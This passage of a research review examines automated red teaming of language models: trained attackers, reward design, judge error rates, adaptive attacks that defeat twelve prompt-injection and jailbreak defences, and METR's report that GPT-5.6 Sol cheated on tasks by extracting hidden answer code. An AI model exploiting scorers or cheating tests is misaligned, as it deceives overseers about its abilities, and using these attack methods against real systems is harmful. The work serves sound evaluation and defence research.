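Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and long episodes are the main causes of success, but their results are more mixed. The dense reward did slightly better against the Llama models, though the intervals overlap. The sparse reward did clearly better against the other two targets, but the comparison favored it because the success rate is calculated almost the same way as that reward. When the researchers added filters to the targets, the dense reward did better in every combination, which fits their view that an attacker learns little from a sparse reward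 it seldom earns.

Of the episode lengths tested (5, 10, 25 and 50 steps), longer ones worked better against the Llama models, 5 steps worked best against Qwen, and length made little difference against Tiny-aya. Two quite different learning algorithms, PPO and DDQN, performed about equally well. Giving the attacker five more kinds of edit made it less successful, probably because it had more to explore in the same training time.

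Adding a bonus of 10 or 20 for reaching a similarity threshold did not help. Subtracting 1 from the dense reward at every step made the attacker worse, most of all against Qwen. If all episodes are equally long, this subtraction lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. The attacker's worse performance would then show that training was sensitive to the size of the reward.

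These comparisons don't measure how much the attacker learned from its reward. The baseline sent harmful questions unchanged, while the full system had proven templates, a helper to rewrite them and a search for the best ones. An agent that chose edits at random would have had the same advantages, but the researchers tested neither such an agent nor random rewards. The reward also guides the search for templates, so a proper control would have to randomise the rewards for the network and for the search separately.

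The papers on the other trained attackers described so far don't report a run with random rewards either. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker improved from about 34 to 85 per cent on its training goals, and some of that gain might have occurred regardless of which attacks earned the reward. Slingshot's rise from 1.7 to 67 per cent seems harder to explain without an informative reward, but the OLMo-2 run that went from 13.5 to 80 per cent is a reason to check.

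### Evidence from inside the model

An attacker that makes a poor move may still be pursuing its goal but acting on a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. The model received the whole maze as text.

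Arghal and colleagues trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on this reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map. They therefore attribute many of the mistakes to an inaccurate internal picture of the maze rather than to a failure to pursue the goal.

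Some of those matches must be coincidences, because the model had only four possible moves. The probe may also detect information that the model does not use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the goal, the model's behaviour changed only if they intervened in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The map is therefore better evidence of what the model represents than of what causes its actions.

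Arghal and colleagues also tested the model in mazes with keys. When it needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An attacker could likewise keep collecting credentials it doesn't need because credentials usually matter in accounts of hacking. The bank could check for this by running matched tests with and without a useless password, as Arghal and colleagues did with keys.

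### Whether behaviour can identify a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and its route fits all three. However specific the description, several goals will always fit what the mouse has done.

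The bank's attacker poses the same problem. If it obtains the invented customer's account number, it may have learned to get that number, any account number, or whatever the judge scores as a success. Its successes in training are consistent with all three.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze without cheese, where a mouse that wants cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. Honest attacks face the same problem on ExploitGym's impossible tasks. If the best achievable result is no better than chance, the numerator and denominator of Everitt and colleagues' formula are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Testers should leave such tasks out of the calculation, but can still use them to see what an attacker does when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

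Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 very small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the maze study, which examined one network's activity on known inputs instead of comparing the weights of many networks. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but prefer observing agents in realistic simulations.

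The experiments that change the reward mostly avoid this objection, because they compare an attacker's behaviour under different rewards without having to identify its goal. If shuffled rewards produce the same attacks as real ones, the bank can conclude that the reward made little difference, whatever the attacker's goal is. Tests that make the attacker choose between two particular goals also avoid the objection. Turner's definition requires one such test, in which the attacker chooses between credit and a real success. The attacker's choice would count against one of the two goals, but it would not show which more specific goal the attacker has.

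A goal-directedness score could change with the choice of subtasks, so it is not a fixed property of the attacker. It is still useful for comparing attackers on the same task, as long as the bank reports which result it measured and how it estimated ability.

Even in the experiments on rewards, the bank must decide what counts as "much the same" behaviour. Two attackers can have equal success rates but use different methods, so the bank should compare the attacks as well as the scores. It also needs several runs with each reward, because training results vary by chance. If runs with the real reward differ from one another as much as they differ from runs with shuffled rewards, the bank has no evidence that the reward mattered.

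## What this does to the results of automated red teaming

A mismatch between an attacker and its purpose can distort a red-team result in either direction. The target looks weaker than it is if the scorer credits failed attacks, and safer than it is if the attacker doesn't pursue its reward, refuses to attack or repeats one approach. Testers can correct for false wins if they know the scorer's error rate, but they can't correct for attacks the attacker never tried.

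### Correcting for false wins

Suppose the bank's scorer counts 30 per cent of attacks as successes. The scorer credits a certain share of the real successes, the true-positive rate (TPR), and a certain share of the failures, the false-positive rate (FPR). If t is the true success rate, the measured rate m is

m = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t),

an equation that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use to show how a scorer distorts results. Collecting the terms in t gives m = FPR + t × (TPR − FPR), so

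t = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the scorer has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, a reported success rate of 30 per cent implies a true rate of (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25 per cent. Out of 1,000 attacks, 250 work. The scorer counts 225 of these as successes, along with 75 of the 750 failures, so a quarter of the reported successes are false.

These error rates are realistic. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that develop over long conversations, compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on 279 samples. The judge counted 9.6 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 14.8 per cent of the successes.

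The correction is least reliable for strong targets. If the bank measured 12 per cent with the same scorer, the true rate would be 2.5 per cent, and about four in five reported successes would be false. The error rates are also estimates. *ATTCK-R* bases its 9.6 per cent false-positive rate on 15 mistakes in 157 failures, so the judge's real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 15 per cent. A measured success rate of 15 per cent would then be consistent with any true rate from zero to about 11 per cent.

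Cruder scorers that look for particular words do much worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that such scorers mark about 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed ones as successful. If 5 per cent of attacks really worked, a scorer like this would report a success rate of 33 per cent, and only about one in seven of its reported successes would be real.

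Scorers can also miss successes, but false successes seem to be more common in at least some tests. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports two manual audits of judges that assessed attacks on AI agents. The auditors checked equal numbers of successes and failures, and every mistake they found was a false success.

Repeated attempts magnify these errors, because testers often count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly credits 1 per cent of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false win after 50 failed attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. A judge that seems accurate on single replies can therefore be useless for picking the best of fifty.

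### When the attacker seeks out the scorer's errors

The correction assumes that the scorer makes mistakes as often on the attacker's results as it did when its error rates were measured. Training can make that assumption false. Suppose none of the bank's attacks work after training, but 30 per cent of them draw replies that fool the judge. The measured rate is again 30 per cent, and the formula, with the old error rates, again gives 25 per cent, although the true rate is zero.

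A scorer's error rate can differ greatly between attacks even when no attacker has trained against the scorer. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three models. One translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. A scorer that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a rate of 96.0 per cent, the highest of the eight. A language-model judge that also considered whether the reply was specific and convincing gave it 2.7 per cent, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 replies selected from one model and found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it. They had not checked the judge against human labels, so 2.7 per cent may not be exact, but a single false-positive rate could not have corrected the first scorer's results for all eight attacks.

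Judges' errors can also depend on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one model's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models. A comparison between models would then partly measure how each one phrases a refusal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on 6,642 replies that people had labelled. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance on average. The researchers had labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the judges would presumably do better on a full set of attempts. But the replies a judge calls harmful determine the reported success rate. The paper finds that many attacks raise their measured success by exploiting judges' mistakes. The researchers consider this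 especially likely for attacks that generate thousands of candidates or use a judge's score to guide their search.

The bank can avoid relying on old error rates by reviewing what its final attacker produced. Suppose people check a random 100 of the judged successes and find 60 real ones, then check a random 100 of the judged failures and find 2 that the judge missed. With a measured rate of 30 per cent, the estimate is

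0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.194,

or about 19 per cent. This estimate remains valid if the attacker has learned to fool the judge, provided that it does not also fool the reviewers. The samples must be random, unlike the 274 suspicious cases that the bank reviewed.

### How much silence proves

Suppose the attacker makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If 1 per cent of such attacks worked, the chance of no successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for attacks like the ones the attacker tried.

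If the attacker wrote 300 versions of one story, the bank's result applies only to that story, and an approach the attacker never tried could work every time. If the attacker refused 250 times and attacked 50 times, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent. Even a true success rate of 1 per cent offers little protection against a persistent attacker, who would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts.

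The bank may care less about a rate than about whether the assistant has a serious fault at all. Suppose it starts out thinking that a fault is as likely as not. Let d be the probability that the attacker would find the fault if there were one. After a run with no success, the probability of a fault is

0.5 × (1 − d) / (0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5) = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

If there is an even chance that a system has a fault, and an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding it finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9 per cent. The 90 per cent figure assumes that the attacker was pursuing its objective. If there is only an even chance that it was, and it would otherwise find nothing, its chance of finding the fault drops to 45 per cent, and the probability that the fault exists after a failed search is 0.55 / 1.55, or 35 per cent.

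Running the same attacker again may help very little. The last column below assumes that the attacker pursues its objective in either all ten runs or none, and that if it does, each run has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding the fault.

| Chance that the attacker pursues its objective | Probability of a fault after one silent run | After ten silent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | Almost 0% |
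| 90% | 16% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 33% |
| 25% | 44% | 43% |

In the fourth row, nine more runs lower the probability only from 35 to 33 per cent, because they don't address the main doubt, which is whether the attacker was pursuing its objective. The first silent run should increase that doubt. If the bank began with even odds, it should think after that run that there is a 65 per cent chance the attacker was not pursuing its objective.

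The bank would do better to spend the money on checking the attacker. It could put a known fault into a copy of the assistant and see whether an attacker trained the same way finds it. It could also alter the reward to see whether the attacker responds. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so finding it would not prove that the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success against the real assistant.

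### Stronger attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much a low attack success rate can depend on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences, most with near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. The table gives the results of their automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the new attack |
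|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training against known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | About 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | About 90% or more |
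| Separate filter | Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if told how the defence works |

MetaSecAlign had previously let through 2 per cent of a standard set of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy at the attacker's task, and the defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

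These results show that the original tests greatly overestimated the defences, but they do not show that the original attackers neglected a reward. Many of those tests used fixed lists of attacks, which involve no reward. Others used general-purpose search methods that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defence. The new attackers had more computing power, more feedback and often a description of the defence, and the study does not measure how much each contributed. Only four of the twelve defences (RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel) were tested against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. False wins are unlikely to explain the new attackers' success, because the researchers checked every attack by hand.

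The AgentDojo results allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers ran a fixed attack and their own search on the same combinations of model and defence. The search used a language model to revise earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
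| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The results from the search suggest that some defences did, but the search still succeeded about half the time or more. The difference between the two results comes entirely from the attacker's method and number of attempts.

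The search missed real faults that people found. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search had attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. The competition doesn't show whether the search needed more runs or better ideas to find the faults it missed.

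The results also depend on what one counts. In one contest, 44 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Spotlighting defence, compared with 29 per cent without it. Participants differed in skill and could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the rate per submission partly reflects who took part, and the higher rate probably does not mean that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

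### Three estimates for one model

Testers have to decide what to do with attempts that exploit the scorer. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, shows how much that decision can matter. The evaluation tested the model's capabilities, not its resistance to attack, but its testers had to make the same decision.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

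| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under that rule. Counting the cheating as success would have made the estimate for GPT-5.6 more than twenty times higher.

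None of the three rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheats might have solved the task another way, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

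The same choice arises in red teaming. Suppose the bank's attacker makes 100 attempts, of which 20 really work, 30 only fool the scorer and 50 fail. The success rate is 20 per cent if the bank counts the 30 false wins as failures, 29 per cent if it discards them, and 50 per cent if it accepts them. Only the 20 per cent figure measures what the attacker achieved, and even that may understate what it could achieve, because the 30 attempts that fooled the scorer could have gone into finding leaks. A target can therefore look weak in the raw score while its real faults go undiscovered.

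### What a target learns from mismatched attacks

Developers often train the target to resist the attacks that a red team found, so errors in testing can become errors in the target.

A target model learns little from a weak attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a target together, rewarding the target more the less the attacker achieved. If every attack in a group fails completely, neither model learns anything from that group. The researchers found that when both models started untrained, the target soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks was easier than inventing good ones.

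They therefore trained the attacker alone before letting the target learn. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, succeeded against the finished target 22 per cent of the time with this preparation and 32 per cent without it. The difference may be partly due to chance, because results without the preparation varied widely across the three training runs. A larger attacker also produced a more resistant target, with a WildJailbreak success rate of 21 per cent compared with 32. But that target answered only 89 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 96, so some of its resistance may reflect a greater reluctance to answer in general.

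If an attacker repeats one approach, the target can end up well defended against that approach but exposed to others. This may have happened with the attacker that kept writing crime fiction.

Training a target on false wins could teach it the wrong lesson. If a scorer penalises a refusal because it quotes a harmful phrase, the target learns to refuse without quoting the phrase, which improves its score without making it safer. If an attacker leaves out the phone number that a filter should catch, and developers still label the text as containing one, training on it teaches the filter to block harmless messages. Off-target credit is less damaging when the other failure is real, because fixing it still helps, but the developers may wrongly believe they have fixed the fault named in the goal. These are predictions, as Liu and colleagues have not tested how such errors affect a target that learns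 alongside its attacker.

The target can also exploit the scorer. When the goal was in English, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the target no reward if more than 30 per cent of the letters in its reply were non-Latin. Otherwise, it might have learned to evade the judge by switching languages.

It helps to keep one measure out of both the attacker's and the target's training. *DACE* (2026) trains the two models together and gives the attacker extra reward for trying neglected kinds of attack. The attacker labels its own attacks, so it could get more reward by mislabelling familiar ones. At three points in training, the researchers used a separate classifier to relabel 4,000 attacks. Attacks whose original labels disagreed with the classifier's received no more of the extra reward on average than the rest, which suggests that the attacker was not mislabelling attacks to get more reward. The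 researchers kept this check out of the reward because the attacker would otherwise have learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

### What a red-team report should disclose

A reader who sees only a success rate can't tell which of these errors it contains. Nguyen and colleagues propose a detailed record for jailbreak tests, which covers the scoring, the number of attempts and the comparisons. An attacker trained on a reward needs a few further checks. At a minimum, a report should give:

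- the definition of success, the scorer's threshold, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals with at least one success;
- the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, what the attacker knew about the defence, and how many attempts the testers excluded and why;
- the success rates of unmodified requests and of the untrained attacker, with the same number of attempts;
- the scorer's error rates on the final attacker's own results, checked by people, and whether the same scorer guided the training;
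- how many attacks pursued the assigned goal, how many were refusals, and how many different approaches they used;
- whether the attacker's behaviour changed when its reward did, and whether it could find a known fault;
- the results of every complete training run, including those that found nothing;
- how well the target still does its ordinary work.

An attacker's success rate needs to be compared with the rate for unmodified requests, because repetition alone can produce a high rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one attempt each, none succeeded. After 100 attempts at each, their language-model judge counted 50 per cent of the requests as successful, while one of the researchers informally reviewed the results and put the figure at about 42 per cent. A trained attacker that reached 50 per cent with 100 attempts per goal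 might therefore be no more effective than repeating the original requests.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against another model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote its requests succeeded on 64 per cent of goals, while one that wrapped them in science fiction succeeded on 32 per cent. When the researchers cut the first attack from five separate searches to one and gave the second five attempts instead of one, the first attack's rate fell to 16 per cent and the second's rose to 66 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success at several budgets.

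A report needs to include the target's performance on ordinary tasks, because a defence can lower the attack success rate by making the target less useful. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding Protect AI's filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

Few published tests could meet all these requirements. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they neither repeated their full experiment nor validated their main judge. When the reported rate is high, the most urgent step is probably to check the scorer on the final attacker's results; when it is low, the attacker needs checking first. "No leaks in 300 attempts" could describe a secure assistant or an attacker that refused 300 times. It would be much stronger evidence of security if the bank could add that the attacks used many different approaches, that nearly all of them sought the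 account number, and that the same attacker found a planted leak in nine of ten runs.
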